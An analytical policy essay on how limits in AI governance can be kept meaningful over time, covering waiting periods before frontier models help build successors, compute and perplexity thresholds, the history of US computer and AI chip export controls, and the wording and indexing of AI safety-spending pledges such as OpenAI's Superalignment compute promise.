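A waiting period is measured in calendar days, so it needs no re-estimation. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, makes "speed limits" one of five principles for a law on frontier AI. The limits are aimed at full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better successors without human guidance. He recommends that developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help build later ones, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile but fairly detailed column, adds that an agency could lengthen the wait and that safety work would probably get a narrow exception.

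Anthropic has set itself a much shorter wait. It will keep each model that "advances the frontier" out of such research for 14 days after training, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). The company calls this an experiment and may lengthen the wait.

A wait of a given length means forgoing more capability when AI is improving faster. If capability doubles every d days, it doubles w/d times during a wait of w days. The table compares a doubling every four months with a hypothetical faster case. Four months is about the pace that the UK AI Security Institute estimated for METR's time horizon in May 2026.

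| Wait | Doublings, if capability doubles every four months | Doublings, if it doubles every 45 days |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 0.11 (8% growth) | 0.31 (24% growth) |
| 60 days | 0.49 (41% growth) | 1.33 (2.5 times) |
| 90 days | 0.74 (67% growth) | 2 (4 times) |

During a 90-day wait, an unrestricted rival could thus advance by about three-quarters of a doubling at the slower pace and two full doublings at the faster one. The people studying the new model get 90 days either way. They still have to recruit experts, run long experiments and hold meetings, and faster AI research doesn't make these tasks much quicker, though AI may help with some of them.

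Regulators should not shorten the wait to match faster progress, and if they change it at all, they should lengthen it. If the doubling time fell to 45 days, keeping the burden at 0.74 doublings would require cutting the wait from 90 days to 33. Reviewers would then have almost two-thirds less time and more to review.

The table overstates what a developer loses, because the developer can keep using its previous model during the wait. Suppose a new model makes research 1.5 times as fast as the old one did, and the next generation takes 180 days with the new model's help. In a 90-day wait, the old model does work that the new one would have done in 60 days. The next generation then takes 210 days, one-sixth longer than without the wait. Now suppose the new model is ten times as fast as the old one and could produce its successor in ten days. During the 90-day wait, the old model does nine-tenths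 of the work, and the new model finishes the rest in a day. The cycle lengthens from 10 days to 91. With a 14-day wait, it would lengthen only to about 23.

So a waiting period slows ordinary development only a little but slows a very fast cycle of self-improvement a lot, which seems to be Amodei's intention. Common Dreams (2026) reports that Andrew Yoon of CivAI, an AI safety nonprofit, told TechCrunch that the proposed waits were "too fast" and that nothing in Amodei's plan would stop progress from accelerating dramatically. By the arithmetic above, he is right about the near future, when a generation still takes months. A waiting period also doesn't limit how much each generation can improve on the last.

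A waiting period set in calendar days still needs a capability measure to determine when it begins. If the wait applies to models that score five index points higher than the last one, a developer can avoid it by releasing a series of models that each gain four. Regulators could prevent this by measuring from the last model that completed a full wait, but errors in the index would then affect which models have to wait. Developers also improve models continually, so the law would have to define when a model is finished.

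The exemption for safety work is another weak point. The same improvement to training software can help researchers both study a model and build a stronger one. *Same Song, New Ticker*, on the blog Tech Trenches, objects that Anthropic decides for itself what counts as safety work, and that outsiders can't check whether it observed the 14 days. Embedded evaluators, another of Amodei's five principles, could check this if they had access to the company's computing records.

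### Knowing the score before training

Capability scores, like effective compute, often come too late for a ban on training to work. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes that developers often learn what a model can do only after building it. The developer can still hold back the release, but thieves could steal the model, and the company could use it internally. Internal use is a concern because the models behind Anthropic's acceleration were unreleased.

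Perplexity avoids part of this problem because a developer can predict it from smaller runs. Suppose three runs with 10^22, 10^23 and 10^24 FLOP reach log-perplexities of 1.100, 0.980 and 0.884. The improvements are 0.120 and 0.096, so the second tenfold increase in compute brings 80% of the improvement from the first. If this pattern continues, log-perplexity will be 0.807 at 10^25 FLOP and 0.746 at 10^26. If the lowest permitted value were 0.740, a regulator could approve the 10^26 FLOP run.

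However, small errors in the test runs become larger errors in the forecast. If the middle run had scored 0.983, the same calculation would predict 0.729 at 10^26 FLOP, and the regulator should refuse. An error of 0.003 in a small run would thus change the forecast by 0.017. More test runs or a safety margin would help, but neither would help much with a new method whose advantage changes with scale. Gundlach and colleagues found that the Transformer's advantage does change with scale.

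The developer can also measure perplexity during the run and stop when it reaches the limit. This makes a perplexity limit much easier to enforce than a limit on benchmark scores or time horizons, which depend heavily on later training. But no one can tell from perplexity what the model will be able to do. Pachocki says it was not at all clear in advance which abilities would appear at which scores, and he doesn't know which to expect at 0.70.

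A capability limit therefore works better with a limit on how much compute can increase at each step. A regulator could allow each new run at most three times the compute of the last model that had passed its tests. Using the formula for S and Ho, Denain and colleagues' estimates for leading models, tripling compute adds about as much capability as seven months of better algorithms. A new method could still surprise the developer, but the same run could not also use a hundred times more compute.

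## What computer export limits show about resetting compute limits

Few limits on AI computing are old enough to have been reset, but the United States has a longer record of resetting limits on computer exports. In 1992, exporters needed a licence for any computer faster than 195 million theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). By March 2002, they could ship a 190,000-MTOPS machine to a civilian buyer in China without one. These limits differ from a cap on training compute because MTOPS measure a machine's speed, calculated from its design. They also required permission for faster machines rather than banning them. But officials repeatedly had to decide how far to raise a limit that technology was overtaking.

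### Ten years of increases

In 1996 the Commerce Department sorted countries into four tiers by risk (Bureau of Export Administration, *Revisions to the Export Administration Regulations*, 1996). From that year on, the table shows the limit for civilian buyers in tier 3, which included China, India, Pakistan and Russia. The figures for 1992, 1994 and February 2000 come from McLoughlin and Fergusson's *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (2006), and most of the others come from the published rules. The last column covers a separate duty, which Congress created in 1997, to notify the government before shipping.

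| Reset | Licence limit (MTOPS) | Growth factor | Notification level caught up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 | – | – |
| 1994 | 1,500 | 7.7 | – |
| January 1996 | 7,000 (military buyers 2,000) | 4.7 | – |
| July 1999 | 12,300 (military buyers 6,500) | 1.8 | 23 January 2000, to 6,500 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 | 1.6 | 14 August 2000, to 12,500 |
| August 2000 | 28,000, now for both | 1.4 | 26 February 2001 |
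| January 2001 | 85,000 | 3.0 | 20 March 2001 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | 2.2 | 3 March 2002 |
| April 2006 | 0.75 weighted teraflops | new unit | – |

From 1992 to 2002 the limit grew 974-fold, roughly doubling every year, but unevenly. In 1996 officials wanted levels that would last 18 to 24 months, but the next increase took three and a half years. According to the Bureau of Export Administration's *Implementation of Presidential Announcement of January 10, 2001* (2001), they then promised a review every six months. They raised the limit twelvefold in eighteen months.

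A simple schedule would have done about as well. If the limit had started at 195 in 1992 and doubled every year, it would have stayed within a factor of about 2.5 of the level officials chose at each reset, though nobody in 1992 knew that doubling was the right rate.

### Why the limit rose

Officials raised the limit to the level above which they thought they could still control exports. In 1996 they expected 7,000 MTOPS computers to become widely available within two years, as workstations with several fast processors reached the ordinary market. A Stanford study behind the 1996 decision judged control below 7,000 MTOPS too expensive and increasingly ineffective, according to a 1998 report by GAO, the office that audits the federal government for Congress. By 2002 a single Itanium, an Intel server chip, reached 6,500 MTOPS. A server with 32 of them reached about 190,000 MTOPS, which became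 the new limit.

Keeping the 1992 limit would have been unreasonable, because by 2004 it would have required a licence to export an ordinary office computer. Most new desktops that year ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, 30 to 60 times the limit.

Buyers could also join ordinary computers into a cluster. Three machines at the 28,000 MTOPS limit have a nominal total of 84,000, so requiring a licence for a single machine of that speed may achieve little. The Bureau of Export Administration gave clustering as one reason for the increase in the limit to 85,000 in January 2001.

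The military uses of a given computer did not disappear as faster ones came on the market. American engineers had designed the F-22 fighter with a 958 MTOPS supercomputer. The 1996 rule identified a significant number of strategic uses at and above 10,000 MTOPS, yet by August 1999 the civilian limit was 12,300 MTOPS. Officials were reducing the real burden on exporters and accepting a loss of protective value. Whether that made sense depended on whether other sellers really had such machines, because a licence requirement protects very little if the buyer can get the same machine elsewhere.

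### What GAO said about the evidence

*Export Controls*, GAO testimony from the late 1990s, concluded that tier 3 countries couldn't freely buy computers above 2,000 MTOPS from foreign suppliers. American manufacturers reported losing no sales to foreign competitors in those countries.

The 2002 increase had even weaker support. The President's report to Congress predicted that 32-processor Itanium servers would be widely available by early 2002 and named ten companies. GAO contacted all ten for its report *Export Controls* (2002) and found that only Unisys was making one. Others planned to start in 2003 or later, or had no plans to, because there was little software or demand for such powerful servers. Commerce officials had not formally studied foreign availability because, they said, the industry had made its case informally.

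The market was also small. In 2001 the Commerce Department received 16 licence applications for computers at or above 85,000 MTOPS and approved 15. Japan, the other leading exporter, sold no such systems to China, Russia or India that year.

The law also required the President to assess military uses and the effect on national security, but GAO found little assessment of either. Officials told GAO that they chose the limit of 190,000 MTOPS based on the market and their ability to enforce a limit. Computers at or below that level could meet 98% of the Defense Department's own computing needs. The Energy Department's nuclear security agency had concluded in 2001 that an effective performance of 10,000 MTOPS or more would be of significant use to China's nuclear weapons designers, and the new limit was 19 times that level.

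The State Department accepted that the justification had gaps, but still argued that clustering had made fast computers impossible to control. But a Defense Department analysis from October 2001 found that a cluster did not match a single high-performance machine. GAO added that clusters could be harder to run than to build, because operators without a manufacturer's software had to do much of the work by hand.

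The State Department was probably right that powerful computers would become easier to obtain, but expected this too early. By 2006 the ranking of the world's 500 fastest computers included Chinese clusters built from ordinary parts. If officials raise a limit two years before the machines are available, buyers get two years of access that the limit could have prevented. An availability index should therefore count machines that independent buyers have received rather than machines that companies have announced, since those companies have an interest in a higher limit.

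### Replacing a worn-out unit

MTOPS became a worse measure as computers changed. Its formula gave credit for short, low-precision operations, which cheap processors had begun to perform for video and sound. This overstated their scientific computing power by up to a factor of two, according to *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) from the Bureau of Industry and Security, formerly the Bureau of Export Administration. GAO also objected that MTOPS ignored how fast a computer fetched data from memory and how well its parts were connected.

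In 2006 the United States switched to Adjusted Peak Performance, which counts only arithmetic on numbers at least 64 bits long. It gives more weight to vector processors, which apply one instruction to many numbers and were more useful for the military work that worried officials. In trillions of operations per second, the formula is

APP = 0.9 × vector speed + 0.3 × other speed

The result is in weighted teraflops. A vector machine with a speed of 1 teraflop scores 0.9, which exceeds the limit of 0.75, while an ordinary cluster of the same speed scores 0.3. An ordinary cluster could therefore reach 2.5 teraflops before its seller needed a licence. The weights of 0.9 and 0.3 are approximations, and the 0.3 reflects average performance across a range of programs.

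MTOPS and weighted teraflops have no fixed conversion rate, so the growth from 190,000 MTOPS to 0.75 weighted teraflops cannot be meaningfully calculated. Officials set the 0.75 limit from scratch, after looking at military needs and at what foreign buyers could already assemble. For some lower limits, they found a chip that matched the old number and calculated its score in the new unit. For example, a limit of 6 MTOPS was close to the score of the Intel 386, a 1980s chip, and became 0.00001 weighted teraflops.

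The replacement took far too long. The Stanford study had called MTOPS a poor benchmark in 1995, more than ten years before it was replaced. One obstacle was that Congress had written MTOPS into the 1998 defence act, and the Commerce Department told GAO in 2002 that only a change in the law could replace it. Officials had also scattered limits through the regulations. They raised the main limit several times but repeatedly overlooked a 500 MTOPS figure in a section on processing times. A compute law could avoid both problems by defining its unit in a technical annex and stating each limit once, with every other provision referring to it.

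Officials also considered counting processors or adding memory and connection speeds to the formula. These alternatives were hard to define or required more confidential data from manufacturers. A more accurate unit can therefore be harder to enforce, and effective compute has the same problem. The new unit also did not end the resets. In 2015, members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of countries that coordinates export controls, agreed to raise the Adjusted Peak Performance limit again, and a rule in the Federal Register (2016) carried out the change.

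### How notice periods slowed the changes

The defence act for fiscal year 1998, which became law in November 1997, required exporters to notify the government before shipping a computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a tier 3 country. If an agency objected within ten days, the exporter needed a licence. The President could raise this threshold, but had to report to Congress and then wait about six months.

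The effect was visible at the next reset. In August 1999 the civilian licence limit rose immediately to 12,300 MTOPS, according to the Bureau of Export Administration's *Revision of High Performance Computer Licensing Policy* (1999). But the higher limit for military buyers did not take effect until 23 January 2000, and until then exporters still had to notify the government of anything above 2,000 MTOPS. Nine days after that date, the administration announced further increases.

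Congress cut the wait for new limits to 60 days in October 2000, while removing a country from tier 3 still took 120 days. The August 2000 increase had started under the old wait, so its notification level of 28,000 took effect only on 26 February 2001. The next level, 85,000, replaced it 22 days later. The shorter wait worked as intended in 2002, when the President reported to Congress on 2 January and the limit of 190,000 applied 60 days later, on 3 March (Federal Register, 2002).

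If the right limit doubles every year, it grows by 41% during a 180-day wait and by 12% during a 60-day wait. If it grows fourfold a year, closer to the pace of the largest AI training runs, it nearly doubles in 180 days. A wait before an increase leaves the limit too strict for a while, which may be acceptable, but a wait before a reduction leaves it too loose. A compute cap that should fall over time could therefore let reductions take effect quickly and require a long notice period only for increases.

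The waiting period gave Congress time but did not guarantee it a good analysis. GAO found the reports inadequate more than once, but the limits still rose.

Agreement with other countries was slower still. Wassenaar members agreed in December 2000 to raise their shared level from 6,500 to 28,000 MTOPS, and the United States applied the change in March 2002, according to the Bureau of Export Administration's *Implementation of the Wassenaar Arrangement List of Dual-Use Items Revisions* (2002). By then the United States had raised its own tier 3 limit to 190,000 without the other members' consent, giving American exporters an advantage. The group followed in December 2002, and the United States made the matching change to its general level a year later, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *High Performance Computer Update* (2003).

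### AI chips designed to fit the rules

In October 2022 the United States began requiring licences for advanced AI chips sold to China. A chip's score was its speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. The government later named this score total processing performance, or TPP. A chip needed a licence if it scored at least 4,800 and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more.

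Nvidia's A100 performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so it scores 312 × 16 = 4,992. Its score and its connection speed of 600 were both over the limits. Nvidia responded with the A800, which calculated just as fast but had a connection speed of 400. The rule covered only chips that met both conditions, so Nvidia could avoid it by reducing whichever feature mattered less to its customers.

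In October 2023 the government dropped the condition on connections, so a TPP of 4,800 was enough by itself to restrict a chip. It also added a limit on performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. This kept manufacturers from avoiding the TPP limit by splitting a powerful chip into several small ones that buyers could join together, much as earlier buyers had clustered computers. Chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 fell into the strictest category if their density was 5.92 or more. For example, a chip with a TPP of 2,000 and an area of 300 square millimetres has a density of 6.7 and falls into that category, but a chip with the same TPP and an area of 800 square millimetres has a density of 2.5 and does not.

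Nvidia then designed the H20, with a TPP just below 2,400, another threshold in the rule. The chip had fast memory, which is valuable for running AI models, but the rule did not measure memory speed. In April 2025 the government required a licence for the H20 as well. Any published limit gives companies a reason to design products just below it, so regulators need to review what the limit measures as well as where it is set.

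The 4,800 limit also became stricter relative to newer chips because it stayed the same. It was 96% of the A100's score but only about 30% of the score of the H200, a later Nvidia chip.

In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI diffusion rule, which limited total quantities as well as individual chips. Close allies faced few restrictions, while most other countries each received an allocation of about 790 million TPP through 2027, equivalent to roughly 50,000 H100s. The allocation was not indexed, so if the world's AI computing grew about fourfold a year, the allocation's share of it would fall by a factor of 16 in two years. In May 2025, two days before most of the rule's requirements were due to take effect, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it.

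### Limits tied to another party's sales or production

In January 2026 the United States loosened its policy on chips for China through a binding regulation. It would consider licences case by case for chips, including the H200, with a TPP below 21,000 and limited memory speed. Even if every other condition was met, the volume of a chip sent to China could not exceed half the volume sold to customers in the United States.

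The "rolling technical threshold" instead ties the limit to the chips China makes itself in large numbers. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on competition with China's Communist Party, proposed it in a nonbinding 2025 letter to the Commerce Department. American companies could sell China chips that were at most slightly better than its own, so the limit would rise as Chinese factories improved. The idea resembles the old computer controls, which also followed what the buyer could get without American help.

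The table shows how these limits respond to a sudden change. It uses invented figures, assuming that American customers buy a million chips, that China's best mass-produced chip has a TPP of 8,000, and that exports are allowed to be 10% better. The last row partially indexes the same limit to the change in Chinese chips, with an exponent of 0.4.

| Limit | At the start | If the reference doubles | If the reference halves |
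|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed TPP limit | 4,800 | 4,800 | 4,800 |
| Half of US sales | 500,000 chips | 1,000,000 chips | 250,000 chips |
| 10% above China's best chip | TPP of 8,800 | TPP of 17,600 | TPP of 4,400 |
| The same, partially indexed | TPP of 8,800 | TPP of about 11,600 | TPP of about 6,700 |

Under the sales-based limit, China is allowed to buy twice as many chips when American demand doubles, even though the chips are no safer to export. Like a frontier-relative cap, this limit preserves a ratio rather than a level of protection, though a government worried mainly about competition may prefer that.

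Sellers can also influence the limit. Each extra chip sold in the United States allows half a chip to go to China. If a company earns $10,000 on each chip it sells in China, an extra American sale can add up to $5,000 in profit there, so the company has a reason to offer discounts at home. The counting period also matters. When American customers move to a newer model, yearly sales of the old one collapse, and the Chinese allowance collapses with them. A limit based on total sales since launch would not fall.

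A sharp increase is easier to justify when the limit is based on production. If China can already mass-produce a chip with a TPP of 16,000, refusing to sell it a similar one protects less than before. But "mass-produce" needs a strict definition, because a government could present a prototype to get the limit raised, and exporters would have an incentive to believe it. In 2002, a check for actual production would have found it at one company out of ten. Partial indexing limits the damage from such an error, but it raises the limit too slowly when the progress is real.

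Even a correct production-based limit covers only the quality of each chip. Suppose China can make 200,000 of its best chips a year and then buys a million imports that are 10% better. Its new computing power is 6.5 times what its own factories would have supplied. A government that wants to limit total computing power therefore also needs to limit quantity. Neither limit works well if the reference falls, because the exporter can stop future sales but can't recall chips it has already shipped.

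## How to keep the value of safety-spending pledges

A company can word a safety-spending pledge in four main ways. In the table, the company starts with revenue of $1 billion, and each of the first three costs it $100 million in the first year.

| Form | Example | What it buys | What makes it shrink |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed sum | $100 million a year | Fewer researchers every year | Rising pay, and growth in the amount of safety work |
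| Indexed sum | $100 million, raised in line with researchers' pay | The same number of researchers every year | Growth in the amount of safety work, or an index that misses part of the cost |
| Share of a base | 10% of revenue | A programme that grows with the company | Falling revenue, or a narrow definition of revenue |
| Share above a trigger | 20% of all profits above $10 billion | Nothing until the company is very profitable | Profits that stay below the trigger or appear in another company's accounts |

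All four also lose value if the company starts calling its ordinary spending "safety".

If a company pledges staff instead of money, rising salaries don't shrink the pledge. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that Anthropic was moving more than 100 technical staff to security, safeguards and alignment (making models pursue the aims their developers intend), after moving dozens in earlier months. The company had about 5,300 employees in September 2026 (thezvi, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*), so 100 people are about 2% of its staff. But that share would fall to about 1% if the company doubled its staff, and a one-time transfer doesn't stop managers from moving people back.

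### OpenAI's promise of 20%

When OpenAI set up its Superalignment team in July 2023 to study the control of superhuman AI, it pledged "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". The words "to date" make this a fixed amount of compute, not a share of OpenAI's future total. If, for example, OpenAI's compute tripled every year, it would have 81 times as much after four years, and the pledged amount would be about 0.25% of the new total (0.2/81).

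The promise also didn't settle how much the team should get each year. A source quoted in Kahn (2024), *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to combat the most dangerous*, said nobody told the team whether the promise meant 20% each year, 5% each year, or 1% or 2% for three years and the bulk in the fourth. The table compares these readings with a true 20% share. It counts the compute of July 2023 as one unit and assumes that OpenAI has 1, 3, 9 and 27 units to use in the four successive years.

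| Reading | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Share of all four years' compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of the original unit every year | 20% | 6.7% | 2.2% | 0.7% | 2% |
| 5% of the original unit every year | 5% | 1.7% | 0.6% | 0.2% | 0.5% |
| 1% of it for three years, then 17% | 1% | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.6% | 0.5% |
| 20% of current compute every year | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |

The most generous reading of the actual wording is therefore worth a tenth of what a casual reader might have expected, and the other two readings are worth a fortieth.

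Kahn reports that OpenAI didn't honor the spirit of even the smaller readings of its pledge. Half a dozen people familiar with the team told him that it never got close to 20% of the July 2023 compute. It received a much smaller amount through the company's ordinary budget, which managers reset every quarter. Those managers routinely refused its requests for extra chips. Tech Brew cites a later *New Yorker* report that the team got only 1% or 2% of OpenAI's compute, on its oldest hardware. OpenAI disbanded the team of about 25 people in May 2024, less than a year after announcing it.

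Kahn's sources disagreed about the cause. Five said the shortage worsened after November 2023, when Ilya Sutskever, who led the team, voted as a board member to dismiss chief executive Sam Altman, who soon returned. Another said it had existed from the start. Sutskever was the only person on the team with enough influence to win arguments about compute, so the team's allocation depended on his standing in the company.

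OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions. Jan Leike, the team's other leader, had already written publicly that the team was sometimes "struggling for compute". Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, replied that safety work must keep rising to match the stakes of each new model. They favoured rigorous testing of models in development over theoretical work on future ones. In their reply, as Kahn quotes it, they don't mention the 20%.

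The evidence comes from anonymous former and current insiders, and OpenAI has published no figures that could confirm or refute it. The four years run until July 2027, so OpenAI could in theory still deliver the compute to other safety researchers. A better promise would have set a minimum for each year in FLOP, named the recipients, and required a public report of how much they used. Counting in FLOP matters because the oldest 1% of a company's chips may supply much less than 1% of its compute.

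A compute pledge is also harder to keep when customers want more compute than the company has. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) calculates that Anthropic's revenue per dollar of compute rose from $0.40 in early 2025 to $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026. By that average, reserving a dollar's worth of compute for safety came to cost the company about five times as much in possible sales, although it helped the researchers no more than before. The average is only a rough guide, because most of Anthropic's compute goes to research rather than customers. A safety team that has to bid for compute every quarter will probably lose more often as the possible sales from that compute grow.

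### Choosing the base

The best-known call for a share pledge is *Managing Extreme AI Risks amid Rapid Progress*, published in *Science* in 2024, in which Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton, Andrew Yao and colleagues asked large technology companies and public funders to put at least a third of their AI research budgets into safety and ethical use. A share this large would remain substantial after a good deal of drift, but its value depends on what "research budget" includes. If it includes all AI research, a company with a $90 million budget spends $30 million on safety and $60 million on other research. If it excludes safety, the same company spends $90 million on other research and another $30 million on safety, which is only a quarter of the $120 million total.

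Anthropic's October 2026 prospectus, the document it had to publish before selling shares, shows how much the choice of base matters. The table applies a hypothetical 10% pledge to four bases. The research compute estimate comes from Tom's Hardware and is a minimum.

| Base | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 | 10% pledge, 2025 | 10% pledge, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $1.16 billion | $16.29 billion | $116 million | $1,629 million |
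| All compute and infrastructure | $2.33 billion | $8.95 billion | $233 million | $895 million |
| Compute for training, research and internal use | $1.20 billion | $5.93 billion | $120 million | $593 million |
| Operating profit | Loss of $2.14 billion | Loss of $0.69 billion | $0 | $0 |

Compute cost Anthropic 201% of its revenue in 2025 and 55% a year later, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues, existential risks* (2026). A pledge to spend a fixed percentage of revenue on safety would therefore have produced half as much as a pledge of the same percentage of compute spending in 2025, and almost twice as much a year later.

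Revenue is the easiest of these bases to check. US rules require auditors to examine the annual accounts in a prospectus, though not normally the half-year ones. But revenue is a poor measure of danger, because a developer can train powerful models long before it sells much. Anthropic had revenue of $41 million in 2023 and an operating loss of $551 million, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses*. It therefore spent about $590 million that year, while a pledge of 10% of revenue would have directed $4 million to safety.

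Revenue also depends on accounting choices. Cloud companies sell Anthropic's models, keep a fee and pass on the rest. Anthropic counts the full sale as revenue and the fee as a cost. These fees grew by $2.7 billion between the first halves of 2025 and 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books on what it costs to build*. If Anthropic had been able to report only what it received after fees, a pledge of 10% of revenue would have shrunk by at least $270 million in the first half of 2026 without any change in the business.

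Profit is a worse basis for a pledge. Anthropic reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for the half-year, but $72.4 billion of it came from notes that investors can exchange for shares. The notes rose in value with the company, and accounting rules treat that rise as a loss. Anthropic made an operating profit of nearly $1 billion in the second quarter, but a pledge tied to net profit would have paid nothing, largely because investors thought the company was worth more.

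Spending on research compute is the base closest to what Bengio and colleagues had in mind, but Anthropic runs its compute as one shared pool and doesn't disclose how it divides the cost. It could shrink that base by describing some research as work for customers, and outsiders couldn't tell. Total compute spending is harder to shrink this way. It should include rented chips as well as purchased ones, because Anthropic rents much of its hardware, in some cases from companies created to borrow money and buy chips for it.

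OpenAI was still a private company in late 2026, so its figures are less reliable. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by capefearadvisors, gives its 2025 revenue as $13.07 billion and its costs as $34 billion, from accounts that the journalist Ed Zitron obtained and the Financial Times verified. A 1% pledge would be $131 million if based on revenue and $340 million if based on costs. A private company's pledge needs a clause requiring it to publish an audited figure for whichever base it uses, since outsiders can't rely on leaks for ten years.

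Total spending on compute, rented or owned, seems the best of these bases for a developer of frontier models because it grows with the systems that need study, even when sales are low. A public funder, which trains few models, can use its AI research budget.

### Shares that start above a trigger

*The Windfall Clause*, a 2020 report by Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues, proposes that AI companies promise in advance to give away part of any extraordinarily large profits. It measures those profits as a fraction of world output, so that inflation and economic growth don't gradually extend the clause to ordinary firms. World output is also hard for any one company to manipulate.

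In an invented schedule, a company pays nothing on profits up to 0.1% of world output, 1% on profits between 0.1% and 1%, and 20% on profits above that. If world output is $100 trillion and the company makes $2 trillion, it pays 1% of $900 billion and 20% of $1 trillion, or $209 billion in total. If AI doubles world output to $200 trillion and the company still makes $2 trillion, it pays 1% of $1.8 trillion, or only $18 billion. The rate depends on the size of the company's profit relative to world output, which makes sense if the aim is to share out exceptional gains.

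The Windfall Clause is meant to share gains. It would work badly for safety research, because the money would arrive after the company had built and sold the systems that needed the research. Anthropic's total annualized revenue was about $46 billion in the second quarter of 2026, less than half the profit that would trigger the first payment in this example. But a company gives up very little by signing such a clause early, so it may agree to a much larger share than it would pay immediately.

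Anthropic's October 2026 pledge combines an immediate contribution with triggers for more, but both are percentages of its stock. The company would put 5% of its shares into a "public benefit fund" if stockholders approve, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic to shift some shares into new ‘public good’ fund*. The board could add 2% of the shares for every 50% that the company's value rises above a baseline. According to news reports, the company was expected to be worth $1.5 trillion to $2 trillion when the shares were first sold, so 5% would be worth $75 billion to $100 billion.

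The announced formula leaves open whether each 50% step is measured from the baseline or from the previous step. If the company reaches four times the baseline, the first reading gives six steps, and the fund could hold up to 17%. The second gives only three steps, at 1.5, 2.25 and 3.375 times the baseline, and a limit of 11%. The Straits Times' *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new ‘public benefit fund’* reports that Anthropic had not yet disclosed the baseline and had promised details of the thresholds in the following months. The extra shares also depend on the board's discretion, and the fund's percentage can shrink if the company issues new stock. If the number of shares grew by 25%, a 5% holding would fall to 4%.

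The uses Anthropic named include donations to nonprofits, direct payments to groups of people, and help with AI's effects on jobs. Some donations might fund safety research, but none of the money is reserved for it. Even a very large pledge doesn't guarantee any money for AI safety unless it sets aside an amount for that purpose.

### Which price index to use

A pledge of a fixed sum loses value faster the longer the payer waits. In October 2025 the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, announced a $25 billion commitment to health and "AI resilience", without a deadline or a split between the two. If it paid $1 billion at the end of each year for 25 years while the cost of the work rose by 5% a year, the money would buy about 56% of what $25 billion could buy at the start. (Investing the unspent money would make up some or all of the difference.)

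Indexing prevents this loss only if the index tracks the cost of safety work. For example, a pledge of $100 million a year might provide $60 million for people and $40 million for compute. The table shows how large the annual sum becomes if consumer prices rise by 3% a year, researchers' pay rises by 10%, and speed per dollar grows 1.3-fold, as Barnett estimated.

| The sum follows | After 5 years | After 10 years |
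|---|---|---|
| Consumer prices | $116 million | $134 million |
| Researchers' pay | $161 million | $259 million |
| Compute prices | $27 million | $7 million |
| The cost of the original staff and compute | $107 million | $159 million |

A pledge indexed to consumer prices would slightly exceed the cost of the safety work for the first five years, but by the tenth year it would fall $25 million short. Cheaper compute offsets rising pay at first, but it can save at most the $40 million originally budgeted for compute, and pay keeps rising. After ten years, people account for 98% of the cost.

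This is an example of Baumol's cost disease. A string quartet still needs four musicians, as it did two centuries ago, but their pay has risen with wages in industries where each worker now produces far more. Safety work that depends on human judgement has the same problem. AI companies compete for the same people, so if better tools make other AI researchers more productive and raise their pay, safety researchers' pay rises too, whether or not they can check more models.

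In August 2026, OpenAI introduced a monitoring system in which a program reads the reasoning of powerful models and sends anything suspicious to an automated investigator, which can alert staff. If staff can't clear an alert within 30 minutes, the model's run stops, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. If there were 1,000 alerts a week and each took a person 20 minutes, the work would take 333 hours, or about eight full-time jobs. If the company ran ten times as much AI and got ten times as many alerts, it would need about 83 people, even if the computing cost nothing. AI may take over some of this checking, but a company that wants people to confirm that its AI is safe can't automate all of it.

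Medical research already has a price index designed for one funder, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which is the main US funder of medical research. The Biomedical Research and Development Price Index tracks the prices of the goods and services NIH pays for, including staff, equipment and supplies. Government statisticians calculate it for NIH, which also publishes projections for later years. The index has usually risen faster than general prices, largely because research employs many highly trained people. Anyone can use it to see how much money NIH would need to keep buying the same research inputs, though Congress still decides whether to raise the budget.

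An AI safety index could work in the same way, with weights taken from what safety teams spend. Pay is the hard part to index, because if the index followed salaries at a handful of AI companies, the companies bound by the pledge would largely set it. The US Employment Cost Index covers far more employers, so no AI company could move it much, and it holds the mix of jobs constant. But it leaves out stock options, which are a large part of pay at some AI companies, so it would probably rise too slowly in a boom. Drafters might add a fixed percentage each year or use the index only for the salary part of the cost. The theory of partial indexation applies if the company can't be expected to bear every jump in pay.

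Tying a safety-spending pledge to a price index can't make safety research keep pace with the models it studies. If compute for experiments has to grow fivefold a year, as it does for the largest training runs, and a dollar buys 1.3 times as much compute each year, spending on experiments must grow by 5/1.3, or about 3.8-fold a year. The $40 million becomes about $34 billion after five years. No company will promise to spend that much, but a company could promise a share of its own compute, which grows along with the training runs. A sensible pledge therefore combines a staff budget that rises with salaries and a percentage of the company's total compute for experiments.

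### What counts as safety

Foreign aid is an example of a share pledge where others decide what counts towards it. In 1970 the United Nations General Assembly set a target for rich countries to spend 0.7% of national income on aid. Because the target is a share of income, economic growth hasn't eroded it, and campaigners can still use it to compare governments. But most governments have never reached it. In 2024 the donor countries in the OECD's aid committee gave 0.33% of their combined national income, and only Norway, Luxembourg, Sweden and Denmark met the target.

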